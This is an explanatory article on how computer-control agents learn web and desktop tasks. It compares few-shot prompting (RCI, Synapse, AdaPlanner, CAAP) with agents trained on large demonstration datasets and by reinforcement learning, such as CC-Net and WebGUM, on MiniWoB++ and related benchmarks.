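# Prompting with a few demonstrations versus training on large datasets for computer-control agents

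## What is a computer-control agent, and what are the ways to teach it a task?

A computer-control agent is a program that carries out an instruction by operating a computer much as a person would. It observes the screen or page, then clicks, types and scrolls until the task is finished. It is also called a computer-use agent or a GUI (graphical user interface) agent.

For years, researchers trained agents specifically for computer tasks, using recordings of people doing the tasks or long runs of trial and error. Sager, Meyer and colleagues reviewed 87 agents in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* and dated a change in approach to the arrival of ChatGPT. After that, most builders started with a large language model, a network already trained to predict text, and told it in words what to do. Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) reported in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*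 that a model instructed this way, with two or three examples per task, matched or beat specially trained agents on a benchmark of small web tasks. How much data this saves, if any, depends on which data one counts.

### One task, step by step

*Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) breaks the forwarding of an email into four actions: click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a textbox, and click "Send". A script could replay those actions, but it could not identify Bob's message or find the textbox if it had moved. Given the instruction "Forward Bob's message to Alice", a computer-control agent receives an observation of the inbox, finds Bob's message and clicks it. The click changes the page, so the agent needs a new observation before it chooses the next action, and this repeats until the task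 is done.

Sager and colleagues give the standard notation. At step $t$ the computer is in some state, which includes every running process, and the agent receives only a partial view of it, the observation $o_t$. It then chooses an action $a_t$:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid i, h_t, o_t)$$

Here $i$ is the instruction, $h_t$ is the history of earlier observations and actions, and $\pi$ is the policy, which gives each possible action a probability. The symbol $\sim$ means the agent draws its action from those probabilities. The loop ends when the agent fulfills the instruction or reaches a step limit. The full record of observations and actions is a trajectory, and a demonstration is a trajectory in which a person or another agent succeeded.

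Some agents keep no history of past screens and actions. That might be enough for forwarding one email, but an agent buying several items in an online shop has to keep track of what is already in the cart. Nearly 60 of the 87 agents in the survey keep some history. Many keep only part of it because screens take up a lot of space. For example, the Android agent in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) receives a description of the current screen and a list of past actions, but not past screens.

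### What the agent observes and what it can do

The most direct observation is a screenshot, in which Bob's message is a patch of pixels. A web page also has HTML code, which the browser turns into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, or DOM. In the small email page that Kim and colleagues used, the sender's name is in an element labelled `email-sender`, which makes Bob easy to find. Phones and desktop systems have a similar structure called the accessibility tree, which lists the buttons, fields and labels on the screen.

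Text of this kind suits language models, since their training data contain a great deal of HTML. But Sager and colleagues expect agents that rely on such text to be brittle, because the helpful labels are optional and real websites often omit them or use them inconsistently. The text can also be too long. Screens in the training data of Li and colleagues hold about 222 elements on average, so their agent receives a filtered list. Some of what a screen shows is also missing from the text. The agent of Kim and colleagues, which receives only HTML, succeeded in just 40% of its attempts to count shapes drawn as an image.

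Many agents combine the two kinds of observation. In *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022) gave their agent, CC-Net, a small image of the page and the page's DOM. Sager and colleagues report that its performance fell by 75% without the DOM, which they take as a sign of how much the tidy code of an artificial benchmark helps.

Actions differ in the same way. An agent can place the mouse at a position on the screen, as a person does. CC-Net, for example, divides the height and width of the page into 51 bins each and picks one bin along each dimension. Alternatively, the agent can name an element and leave the position to the software. Liu and colleagues allowed two actions of this type, `Click(e)` and `Type(e,t)`, where `e` is an element of the page and `t` is a string copied from the instruction. This leaves the agent far fewer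 choices but rules out actions such as dragging, and only 40 of the 80 tasks then public could be done with those two actions.

CC-Net and the agent of Kim and colleagues enter text differently, which matters when comparing their scores. CC-Net normally picks its text from a short list of strings that the environment supplies for the task, so it enters Alice's name by choosing the right item. The agent of Kim and colleagues has to produce the characters itself.

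Grounding is the step between an agent's intention and its action. A browser cannot execute "Click the email from Bob" until something connects the phrase to a particular element or point on the screen. An agent can fail at this step even when its plan is good.

### Four ways to obtain a policy

Every agent runs the same loop, but the methods of teaching an agent differ in where the policy comes from. Below, $\pi_\theta$ is a policy computed by a neural network with weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts.

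Behavioural cloning is imitation. Somebody records demonstrations, and training adjusts the weights until the network assigns high probability to the actions in the recordings:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recorded steps. Each step pairs a context $x$ (instruction, history and current observation) with the action $a$ that the demonstrator took, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is zero if the network assigns probability 1 to every demonstrated action, and it grows as those probabilities fall. When training starts from scratch, the weights are random, so the network has to learn from the demonstrations what "forward" means as well as where to click. Cloning needs only the recordings, not a live computer, during training, but it gives the network no practice in recovering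 from mistakes that the demonstrators never made.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same idea to a model that has already been through pretraining on text, or on text and images. The action is now a piece of writing, and the model learns to produce it one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid y_{<k},\, x)$$

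Here $y$ is the demonstrated response, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $y_k$ its $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ the tokens before it. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a recent agent with openly available weights, uses this form of the loss. *GUI-Libra* (2026) and *Learn from Move* (2026) use nearly the same loss, and in both the response can include written reasoning before the action. The loss has hardly changed since agents were trained from scratch, but training now starts from a pretrained model that can already read the instruction and the page. The demonstrations need not come from people. For example, UI-Mate learns from the filtered attempts of other agents.

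Reinforcement learning replaces the recordings with a score. The agent tries the task, a reward function judges the attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The aim is to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over trajectories that the agent itself produces with weights $\theta$, $T$ is the last step, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the only reward is a point for success at the end, $J$ is simply the probability of completing the task. In the setting of Liu and colleagues the agent earns +1 for an email correctly forwarded and −1 for anything else, and it learns the result only at the end. An untrained agent that clicks at random will almost never forward the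 right email to the right person, so it may go through a great many attempts with nothing to learn from.

This method therefore needs many attempts and an environment where failed attempts do no harm. Somebody must also write the reward function. This takes a few lines of code for a toy inbox, but real desktop software rarely provides a reliable signal that the task is complete, as *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out.

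In practice, builders usually combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and the email task shows why. Kim and colleagues list CC-Net's results on a version of the task with varied wording. The agent never succeeded when trained by cloning alone. It also scored zero with reinforcement learning alone, though Kim and colleagues estimated that figure from a published graph. It succeeded every time when trained with both at once.

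Prompting leaves the weights as they are. The builder writes a text that explains the permitted actions, adds some worked examples if there are any, and appends the instruction and the current observation:

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\,\cdot \mid p,\, d_1,\dots,d_k,\, i,\, h_t,\, o_t)$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the fixed weights of the existing model, $p$ is the explanatory text, and $d_1$ to $d_k$ are the demonstrations. The prompt is zero-shot when $k=0$ and few-shot when it includes a handful of demonstrations. There is no loss to minimise. The model's ability to do better because of examples in the prompt is known as in-context learning, and the improvement disappears when the examples are removed. They have to be included again for the next attempt, and they take up space that the page also needs. In some of the email tasks, Kim and colleagues had to limit the inbox to between three and six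 emails because their models could take in only a limited amount of text.

Prompting was the first of the four methods to be used for agents built on pretrained models that can process images. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a progression from zero-shot prompting to supervised fine-tuning and then to reinforcement learning. The methods can also be combined. UI-Mate goes through both kinds of training and can take demonstrations in its prompt.

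### The benchmark behind the comparison

Most of the early evidence comes from MiniWoB++. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced its predecessor, MiniWoB, to provide web tasks that were reproducible and had a well-defined reward. Liu and colleagues then added harder tasks, with longer sequences of steps, shifting layouts and looser wording. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the software, says it includes over 100 environments.

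Each task is a miniature web page, 160 by 210 pixels in Liu and colleagues' version, with a written instruction. Some tasks require a single click on a button, while others involve booking a flight, deleting a file through a terminal or winning at tic-tac-toe. The tasks are short, averaging 2.3 steps according to Li and colleagues. A program generates a fresh instance for every attempt, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising positions. In the email-forwarding task, the emails change, and two variants also change the wording of the instruction, one using 30 templates and the other 100, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments List*.

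A separate program assigns the reward, which by default shrinks as time passes. In the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide, for example, a correct click after two seconds earns about 0.8. Humphreys and colleagues, however, did not discount their scores for time. Agents are usually scored by their success rate, the share of test attempts that end with a positive reward. Averages on MiniWoB++ do not always cover the same tasks. Liu and colleagues tested 40 tasks from the original set plus some of their own, Humphreys and colleagues tested 104, and Kim and colleagues tested 55.

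Later benchmarks moved towards real software. AndroidControl, from Li and colleagues, contains 15,283 human demonstrations in 833 Android apps, with separate tests for apps and kinds of task absent from the training data. *OSWorld* (2024) sets 369 tasks on real operating systems, and a script checks the machine's final state to decide whether the agent succeeded (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 workflows, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes for tasks in the first OSWorld. The newer benchmark gives partial credit at an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

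### Which samples does prompting save?

"Fewer samples" can mean fewer whole demonstrations, fewer single actions within them, or fewer attempts during reinforcement learning. Even specialists mix these up. Humphreys and colleagues collected 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people in about 6,300 hours of work, but Sager and colleagues describe the same data as 2.4 million "human-labeled actions". That averages nine or ten seconds per item, which is plausible for a small task from beginning to end but slow for one click.

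The 2.4 million demonstrations cover 104 tasks, an average of about 23,000 per task, which is the number to compare with the two or three examples in a prompt. The comparison is imperfect because Humphreys and colleagues trained one agent on all the tasks together. They found that it learned more efficiently than agents trained on one task each, so part of what it learned about any task came from demonstrations of the others.

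Agents without a pretrained language model can also learn from a few demonstrations. In 2018, Liu and colleagues built one that needed only 3 to 10 per task. It used them to narrow down which actions to try, then learned from its own attempts. Those attempts, together with a reward function for each task, made up for the small number of demonstrations.

Prompting relies instead on data that others have already used to train the model. Kim and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in their main tests. OpenAI had pretrained both models on a vast body of text, then tuned them to follow instructions and trained them on people's judgements of their answers. This training wasn't done specifically to teach the models to forward emails, and the count of two or three examples doesn't include it.

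Prompted and trained agents can be compared on two quantities. The first is the number of demonstrations, attempts and reward functions that someone must supply for each new task, given the models that already exist. The second is all the data that went into the agent, including data that other people supplied for other purposes. The 2023 result concerns the first quantity, which is the practical one for someone who wants to automate one more task. That quantity cannot show that a prompted agent learned from less data overall.

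## Why did agents trained for the purpose need so many demonstrations?

People can do most MiniWoB++ tasks without practice, yet Humphreys and colleagues recorded 2.4 million demonstrations to teach the tasks to CC-Net. There are two standard explanations for needing so much data. An agent that learns by imitation enters situations its demonstrations don't cover as soon as it makes a mistake, and an agent that learns by trial and error may never come across a success to learn from. A network that starts from random weights also has to learn to read, and the experiments on MiniWoB++ suggest that much of the data went into teaching it to do so.

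### How an imitator's mistakes add up

An agent that has learned from recordings to forward emails might open the wrong message one time in a hundred. Cloning has given it no practice on that screen, so its next action is little better than a guess and may lead to an even less familiar one.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$. The demonstrator's policy is $\pi^*$. On the screens that the demonstrator would reach, the agent chooses a different action with probability $\epsilon$. Then

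$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of at least one mistake in $T$ steps, which can be as high as $T\epsilon$. The other comes from the steps after a mistake, each of which may incur the full cost. With an error rate of 1%, the extra cost is at most 0.25 for a task of 5 steps and at most 25, a hundred times as much, for a task of 50 steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a problem that comes close to this worst case. A program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. If it errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct, the paper's formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps rather than one, because each wrong output becomes the next input.

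If the error rate is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, the bound also implies that a task twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

In DAgger, the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, the agent acts, an expert gives the right action for each screen it reaches, and the agent is retrained on the enlarged dataset. The extra cost then grows with $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. Opening the wrong email does little harm because the expert can go back, but nobody can undo a click on "Send". DAgger also needs an expert available throughout training, so a fixed set of recordings is not enough. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it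 can consult the expert as it learns.

The quadratic bound is too pessimistic, however, for tasks like those in MiniWoB++. It allows for a penalty at every step, but most of these tasks are scored only once, at the end. An attempt can fail only once, so an error rate of 1% per step adds at most 4 percentage points to the failure rate of a four-step task.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, the one that builders of computer-control agents ordinarily use, and showed that the number of demonstrations need not grow with the length of the task at all. Their result requires a limit on the total reward and a single set of weights that chooses the action at every step. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way on the same screen, the agent's expected shortfall is at most of the order of

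$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training has to choose from. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, imitators did no worse on longer runs than on shorter ones.

The guarantee holds only if the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates, and 77 crowdworkers do not all behave the same way. Still, the formula is a reason to focus on $\log|\Pi|$ rather than $T$, because $\log|\Pi|$ measures how much the agent has to learn in training. A longer task needs more data if it requires a more complicated policy, and a network that starts with random weights has to learn the whole policy.

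### Rewards that random clicking rarely finds

Reinforcement learning can work without recorded demonstrations, but it needs a first success to learn from. If a random attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. If a task has four steps, and only one of 20 possible actions is right at each step, that average is 160,000 attempts.

Random exploration is much less likely to earn a reward on real pages. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the flight search form from the Alaska Airlines mobile site, which has more than 200 page elements and takes at least 11 actions to complete. They estimated that a random agent had less than a $10^{-20}$ chance of earning any positive reward, even though the form gave partial credit for correct fields. At a thousand attempts per second, the agent would need about three billion years to earn its first reward.

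The flight-booking task in MiniWoB++ is smaller, but Humphreys and colleagues count over 1.9 billion possible permutations of it. *Learning to Navigate the Web*, an earlier study of reinforcement learning for web agents, gives more than 14 million possible instructions for its own flight-booking environment. With so many versions, an agent will rarely meet the same one twice, so a lucky success is of little use unless the agent learns how the instruction relates to the form. The counts don't measure the odds against a random success, which depend on how many actions have to go right in a row.

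Demonstrations shorten the search, and the number required depends heavily on how the builder uses them. Liu and colleagues turned each demonstration into a set of "workflows", which are sequences of loosely described actions such as "click an element near the text 'Bob'". Their agent explored only within those sequences, and they trained a neural network on its successful attempts. On several of the hardest tasks, the network scored higher with this method and 10 demonstrations than with cloning, ordinary reinforcement learning and 1,000 demonstrations. On a simpler version of the airline form, the method achieved an average reward of 0.97 out of 1 with one demonstration. The best earlier result was 0.57, with around 80 demonstrations.

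The cloned network tended to press "Submit" before ticking all the required boxes, probably because every recording includes a click on "Submit" while the boxes differ between recordings. So there was evidence by 2018 that these tasks did not inherently require thousands of demonstrations. But the method that produced this evidence relied on a hand-designed language for describing actions and on limiting the agent to clicking and typing.

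A model that already succeeds now and then can also learn more easily from rewards that come only at the end of a task. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI has since trained agents on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines at once, grading only their final results.

### From 17 hours of recordings to 6,300

In *World of Bits*, Shi and colleagues had combined cloning with reinforcement learning to train an agent that used a mouse and keyboard and worked mainly from pixels. They had 17 hours of human data, about ten minutes per task. According to Humphreys and colleagues, the agents trained by cloning alone solved only 5% more tasks than a random policy. With reinforcement learning added, the agent did very well at closing a dialog box and using a colour wheel, but scored 0.03 out of 1 on the email inbox and zero on logging in and booking a flight.

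Researchers then tried to make the problem easier by letting agents act directly on page elements, ordering the training tasks from easy to hard, or restricting exploration, as Liu and colleagues did. These methods worked well on some tasks. DOM-Q-Net, a 2019 agent trained only by reinforcement learning, had perfect scores on logging in and using a search engine, but only 0.54 on the email inbox. However, each team reported results for only part of the benchmark.

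Humphreys and colleagues returned to the 2017 recipe, suspecting that it had mainly lacked data. Their agent, CC-Net, works in stages:

- A convolutional network, a standard design for processing images, turns a picture of 165 by 220 pixels into 154 vectors (lists of numbers), one for each cell of a grid.
- A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, turns the instruction and the text of each page element into vectors as well.
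- A larger transformer with eight layers combines the image with the text.
- Two layers of a recurrent network carry information from one step to the next.
- The output is one of ten types of action, such as moving the mouse, clicking or pressing a key, together with the position, key or piece of text that the action needs.

CC-Net had a rudimentary language system. Its vocabulary contained 370 words, and all other words shared 1,000 further slots, so two unrelated words could land in the same slot and be indistinguishable to the model. It learned what words meant while training on the tasks.

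Using a mouse and keyboard also made each task longer. CC-Net moves the pointer and clicks as separate actions, so it takes about nine actions to forward an email, compared with four in the scheme of Liu and colleagues. An attempt could run to 300 steps.

The participants' 6,300 hours come to roughly three years of full-time work for one person. Humphreys and colleagues discarded the recordings that had failed, about 5% of the total, cut out pauses and set aside 310,000 recordings for testing. They then trained the network both to match the human actions and to earn reward in its own attempts, giving the two objectives equal weight. The objectives complement each other because imitation brings the agent close enough to success to find some reward, while its own attempts give it practice on the screens that its mistakes lead to.

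CC-Net and the human participants both averaged 0.935 over the 104 reported tasks. Cloning alone, with the same millions of demonstrations, averaged about 0.30. It was nearly perfect at clicking a single button or text field but scored close to zero at logging in or booking a flight. Compounding errors would produce that pattern, but the longer tasks also require more reading, and we can't separate the two effects from these scores. Cloning alone also scored only 0.01 at looking up a value in a table.

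CC-Net and people had equal average scores, but they differed widely on some tasks. CC-Net scored 0 on deleting a file through a terminal, while people reached 0.88 after some training. On a task with moving targets, CC-Net scored 0.88 and people scored only 0.18, most likely because of network delays on the participants' side.

The scaling experiment is the most direct evidence of how much data this method needed. With a thousandth of the recordings, about six hours' worth, the network quickly overfitted, meaning that it learned those particular recordings but did not carry over to new ones. Its score was not significantly better than with reinforcement learning alone. Performance kept improving as recordings were added, up to the full dataset. *World of Bits* had only 17 hours of recordings, near the bottom of that range, which explains much of why its 2017 results were poor.

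This curve describes only one training method, though. When Humphreys and colleagues cut the data, they changed little else except to give imitation less weight, and they acknowledge that a different algorithm or network might have done better with small datasets. They also ran each condition only once, because training was expensive. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can end with different scores, so small gaps between conditions may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.30 and 0.935 is very unlikely to be.

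A single agent trained on all 104 tasks learned more efficiently than separate agents because of transfer between tasks. That transfer makes sense if much of what each agent had to learn was common to all the tasks, such as finding the button that an instruction names.

Humphreys and colleagues anticipated the objection that 2.4 million demonstrations is a lot. They replied that collecting the data is a one-time cost, that the dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than those used for language models, and that research into methods that need less data can easily cost more than collecting it. This is a fair defence for a laboratory that wants one agent for these 104 tasks. It is weaker for someone who needs a task outside that set, because the transfer experiment measured how efficiently the agent learned tasks in its training set, not how well it did on others. The comparison with language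 models also stopped favouring CC-Net once developers could start from a language model whose training data someone else had already paid for.

### What pretraining saved

In *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, Gur, Nachum and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5, a language model that Google had pretrained on ordinary text. They used 12,000 public demonstrations of 62 MiniWoB tasks, or about 200 per task, and no reinforcement learning. The resulting agent, WebN-T5, receives the instruction, the page's HTML and its own past actions as text, and writes the next action. On the 48 tasks used for comparison, its largest version succeeded in 51.8% of attempts. This was 16 percentage points more than CC-Net achieved by cloning alone, though CC-Net used 192 times as much data.

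That ratio overstates what pretraining contributed, since WebN-T5 picks a page element by its number while CC-Net has to steer a mouse. Gur and colleagues removed this difference in a second experiment by training the same network from random weights on the same 12,000 demonstrations. Its success rate was 11.1%, so pretraining added about 40 percentage points, even though T5's pretraining text had not included HTML. The untrained network did as well as the pretrained one only on tasks where it could match words in the instruction to words on the page. It also often wrote actions in an invalid format, so it had to learn how to write actions as well as how to read instructions and pages.

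More demonstrations then closed most of the remaining gap. Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Web Navigation with Instruction-Finetuned Foundation Models*, built WebGUM from a version of T5 that had already been through instruction tuning, and added a network for reading screenshots. They list these average success rates on MiniWoB++:

| Agent | Pretrained language model | Demonstrations | Reinforcement learning | Success rate |
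|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Net, cloning only | None | 2.4 million | No | 32.0% |
| WebN-T5 | T5 | 12,000 | No | 48.4% |
| WebGUM | Instruction-tuned T5 | 401,000 | No | 94.2% |
| CC-Net, full training | None | 2.4 million | Yes | 93.5% |

The figures for WebN-T5 and for CC-Net with cloning only differ slightly from those above because the averages cover different sets of tasks.

WebGUM matched the fully trained CC-Net without reinforcement learning, and its demonstrations came from other agents instead of people. Furuta and colleagues first ran a fine-tuned model of the WebN-T5 type 100 times on each task and kept the 2,800 successful attempts. They fine-tuned a stronger model on those, ran it 10,000 times per task and kept 347,000 successes. For tasks it handled badly, they added 54,000 demonstrations from Synapse, an agent that works by prompting. A small WebGUM trained on only the first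 2,800 demonstrations succeeded more than 60% of the time.

This procedure still needs a reward function to identify successful attempts, but it sharply reduced the human labour. CC-Net used about 23,000 human demonstrations per task, whereas the chain of models behind WebGUM started with the about 200 per task that Gur and colleagues used.

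## How can a language model do the same tasks from two or three examples?

Kim and colleagues did no training, whereas the models behind WebGUM needed several rounds of it. They put a few worked examples into the prompt of an existing language model, had the model check its own plan, and turned its replies into clicks and keystrokes. They called the method RCI because the model "recursively criticizes and improves" its output.

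### How RCI chooses an action

The prompt lists the actions that the agent can take and gives a few example tasks, each with a plan. The new instruction and the page's HTML follow. RCI then has five steps:

1. The model drafts a step-by-step plan.
2. It looks for problems in the draft, using the example plans as a comparison, and writes an improved plan.
3. It derives the next action from the improved plan and the list of actions already taken.
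4. It adjusts that action to fit the current page.
5. The software checks whether it can execute the action as written. If it can't, the model rewrites the action, with up to three tries.

The first two steps happen once per attempt, and the other three happen before every action:

$$\underbrace{q_0 \;\to\; c \;\to\; q}_{\text{once per attempt}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{a_t^{\text{plan}} \;\to\; a_t^{\text{page}} \;\to\; a_t}_{\text{before every action}}$$

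Here $q_0$ is the draft, $c$ is the criticism and $q$ is the improved plan. The action $a_t^{\text{plan}}$ follows from the plan, $a_t^{\text{page}}$ is that action adjusted to the page, and $a_t$ is the version the software executes. One model with fixed weights generates all of them.

Kim and colleagues call the three parts of the procedure task grounding (the plan), state grounding (the fit to the page) and agent grounding (the format). They use "grounding" more broadly than usual.

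The model criticises its plan before acting, so it can rely only on the examples, the first page and what it learned in pretraining. When it adjusts an action in step 4, it can also use the effects of its earlier actions on the page.

### Deleting a file, step by step

In one MiniWoB++ task, the agent must use a simulated command-line terminal to delete a file with a certain extension. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a later paper on prompting, reproduces an RCI demonstration for this task. The instruction is to delete a file ending in ".gif", and the demonstration is a three-point plan: type `ls` to list the files, type `rm [filename]` to delete the right one, and press Enter after each command. The demonstration includes no screens or keystrokes from an actual attempt.

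Suppose the new instruction asks the agent to delete a file ending in ".rb", and the model's draft says to type `ls` and then `rm` with the filename. The draft leaves out the Enter key, which the example includes, so the model adds it. The agent first types `ls`, which needs no adjustment because the terminal is still empty. After the agent presses Enter, the page lists two files, `script.zip` and `notes.rb`.

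The plan now calls for `rm [filename]`, which would fail if the agent typed it literally. In step 4, the model reads the listing and changes the command to `rm notes.rb`. If the model writes this as a conversational sentence, the software doesn't recognise an action, so the model has to rewrite it as a plain typing command. The agent then presses Enter again to delete the file.

The example is useful mainly because it shows what a plan should look like and how this terminal behaves. It doesn't need to explain `ls` and `rm`, since text about such commands is common in pretraining data.

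### What RCI scored and where it failed

On 55 tasks, RCI scored an average of 41 percentage points higher than WebN-T5-3B, the largest of the models that Gur and colleagues had fine-tuned on 12,000 demonstrations. Kim and colleagues also compared RCI with composites made by taking the best published agent's score on each task. RCI was 37 points above the composite for agents trained with supervised learning, 27 points above the one for reinforcement learning, and less than one point above the one for agents trained with both.

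CC-Net on its own may still have been slightly better. *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) lists averages over 53 of the tasks of 94% for CC-Net and 91% for RCI with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. However, CC-Net could pick its text from a list, while RCI had to write it. Kim and colleagues report that RCI scored six points higher than a version of CC-Net without the list.

The two agents also failed on different tasks. RCI deleted the file in every attempt at the terminal task, while CC-Net scored zero. The list of strings might partly explain the difference, because the filename appears on the screen but not in the instruction.

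RCI scored only 0.20 at guessing a hidden number from hints of "higher" or "lower", 0.56 at tic-tac-toe and 0.58 at choosing an item from an autocomplete menu. Kim and colleagues attribute such failures to difficulty with long-range planning and multi-step reasoning. The number game also requires the agent to remember earlier hints, and RCI's prompt includes past actions but not past pages.

Kim and colleagues then removed the three kinds of grounding one at a time. Each removal lowered the success rate by a broadly similar amount, but on different tasks:

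- Without the plan, the agent did much worse on tasks with many actions, such as ticking a long list of checkboxes.
- Without the adjustment to the page, it had trouble with tasks like the terminal, where the first screen doesn't contain everything it needs.
- Without the format repair, success on the easiest tasks fell by 60%. The model often knew what to do but wrote it in a form that the software couldn't execute.

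The experiment on task grounding removed the plan instead of keeping the uncriticised draft. It is therefore evidence that planning helps, but it can't show how much criticising the plan added.

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *CAAP*, got a lower overall average than originally reported, 76.9%, when they ran the published RCI code 50 times on each of the 47 tasks listed with it. When they asked about the difference, Kim and colleagues, who developed RCI, replied that they no longer had the complete logs of their experiments. The tasks aren't exactly the same as in the original average, and the hosted model may have changed. A score of 77% would still put RCI well ahead of WebN-T5 but clearly behind CC-Net.

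Cho and colleagues then replaced RCI's prompts with their own, keeping the demonstrations, task instances and language model the same. The average rose to 84.0%. They observed that RCI's rounds of criticism sometimes changed correct plans. They instead prompted the model to review the page and its past actions. This suggests that self-criticism is less useful when the model has no new information.

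### Showing the model whole attempts

Zheng and colleagues' agent, Synapse, shows the model complete successful trajectories instead of plans, and has no self-correction step. For the terminal task, an example starts with the empty terminal, then gives the actions: type `ls` and press Enter. It then shows the resulting screen, with `script.zip` and `shark.gif`, and the next actions: type `rm shark.gif` and press Enter. The current attempt follows in the same format, and the model continues it.

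This gives the model a record of past pages as well as past actions. It also lets the model write several actions in a row and stop when it needs to see the page again. The terminal task then takes two requests for actions instead of four, which leaves fewer chances for error.

Whole trajectories take up a lot of space in the prompt, so Synapse first shortens each page to what matters for the task. For an email inbox, the prompt includes full pages paired with short versions, and the model then writes a short version of the new page. The flight-booking page is too long for this, so the model writes a small program that extracts the relevant flights.

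With gpt-3.5-turbo and 50 attempts per task, Synapse averaged 99.2% on 64 tasks. It scored 100% on the number game and 98% on the autocomplete menu, where RCI had reached 20% and 58%. RCI's failures on these tasks were therefore due more to its prompts than to the limits of models of that generation. Shortening the pages also raised success from 52% to 100% on a version of the email task with varied wording, partly because more examples fitted into the prompt.

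Synapse needed demonstrations for only 48 of the 64 tasks. For each new instruction, it searches a store of examples for similar tasks and adds them to the prompt. It succeeded almost every time on the 16 tasks without demonstrations of their own, though many of these closely resemble tasks in the store. For instance, Synapse could forward an email using examples of another email task.

The method did much worse on Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded human tasks on real websites. With GPT-3.5, Synapse chose the same action as the person in 31% of steps on websites it had examples for, and it got whole tasks right only 2.4% of the time. Another valid route to the same goal counts as a failure. Retrieving similar examples instead of using a fixed set added 1.4 percentage points to the step score on these websites but only 0.2 points on sites from unfamiliar domains, so an example has to be fairly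 close to the new task to help much.

### Revising the plan during the task

Once RCI begins to act, it can adjust its next action but not its plan. This may not be enough if the plan is wrong. Sun and colleagues built AdaPlanner to rewrite the plan when something unexpected happens.

AdaPlanner's model writes its plan as a Python function divided into smaller goals. Each goal ends with an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the goal has been reached. If the check fails, the software sends the model a report of what has happened so far, and the model revises the plan and continues from the point of failure. The plan can also call the language model. In the terminal task, for example, such a call could pick the right filename out of the listing.

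Its average on 53 tasks was 92.9%, close to the 91% that Sun and colleagues list for RCI. The split between tasks is more informative:

| Tasks | RCI | AdaPlanner |
|---|---|---|
| 9 tasks where the page's HTML changes after certain actions | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 44 other tasks | 92.7% | 93.2% |

Nearly four fifths of the total improvement came from the nine tasks where the agent could learn from changes to the page. These include the number game, tic-tac-toe and a login form interrupted by a pop-up. But the use of feedback isn't the only difference between the two agents. AdaPlanner's success rate fell from 93% to 66% when Sun and colleagues had the model write plans in ordinary language instead of code. Code leaves less room for vague or invented actions, and it can be checked before it runs.

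AdaPlanner can also create some of its own examples. It started with 38 human-written demonstrations, tried tasks it had no examples for, and saved 21 of its successful solutions. It kept a solution only if adding it to the prompt raised the success rate. In a separate test with no initial demonstrations, one round of this process improved success by about 15%. This reduces human work, but the agent still depends on MiniWoB++'s reward functions to tell which attempts succeeded, even though it does no training.

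### Working from the screen alone

RCI, Synapse and AdaPlanner all read HTML, which a desktop program usually doesn't have. The CAAP agent works from screenshots and acts only through the mouse and keyboard. One vision model finds the buttons, fields and other elements on the screen, and a second describes each one in words. GPT-4 receives these descriptions along with the instruction, the past actions and any demonstrations, and chooses what to do.

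Cho and colleagues' agent averaged 94.5% on 73 tasks. They used 97 demonstrations, between zero and five per task, which one person recorded in about two hours. They had GPT-4 add a reason for each demonstrated action. They excluded tasks that required recognising colours, and tasks with elements that the vision models couldn't handle or that lay outside the visible area.

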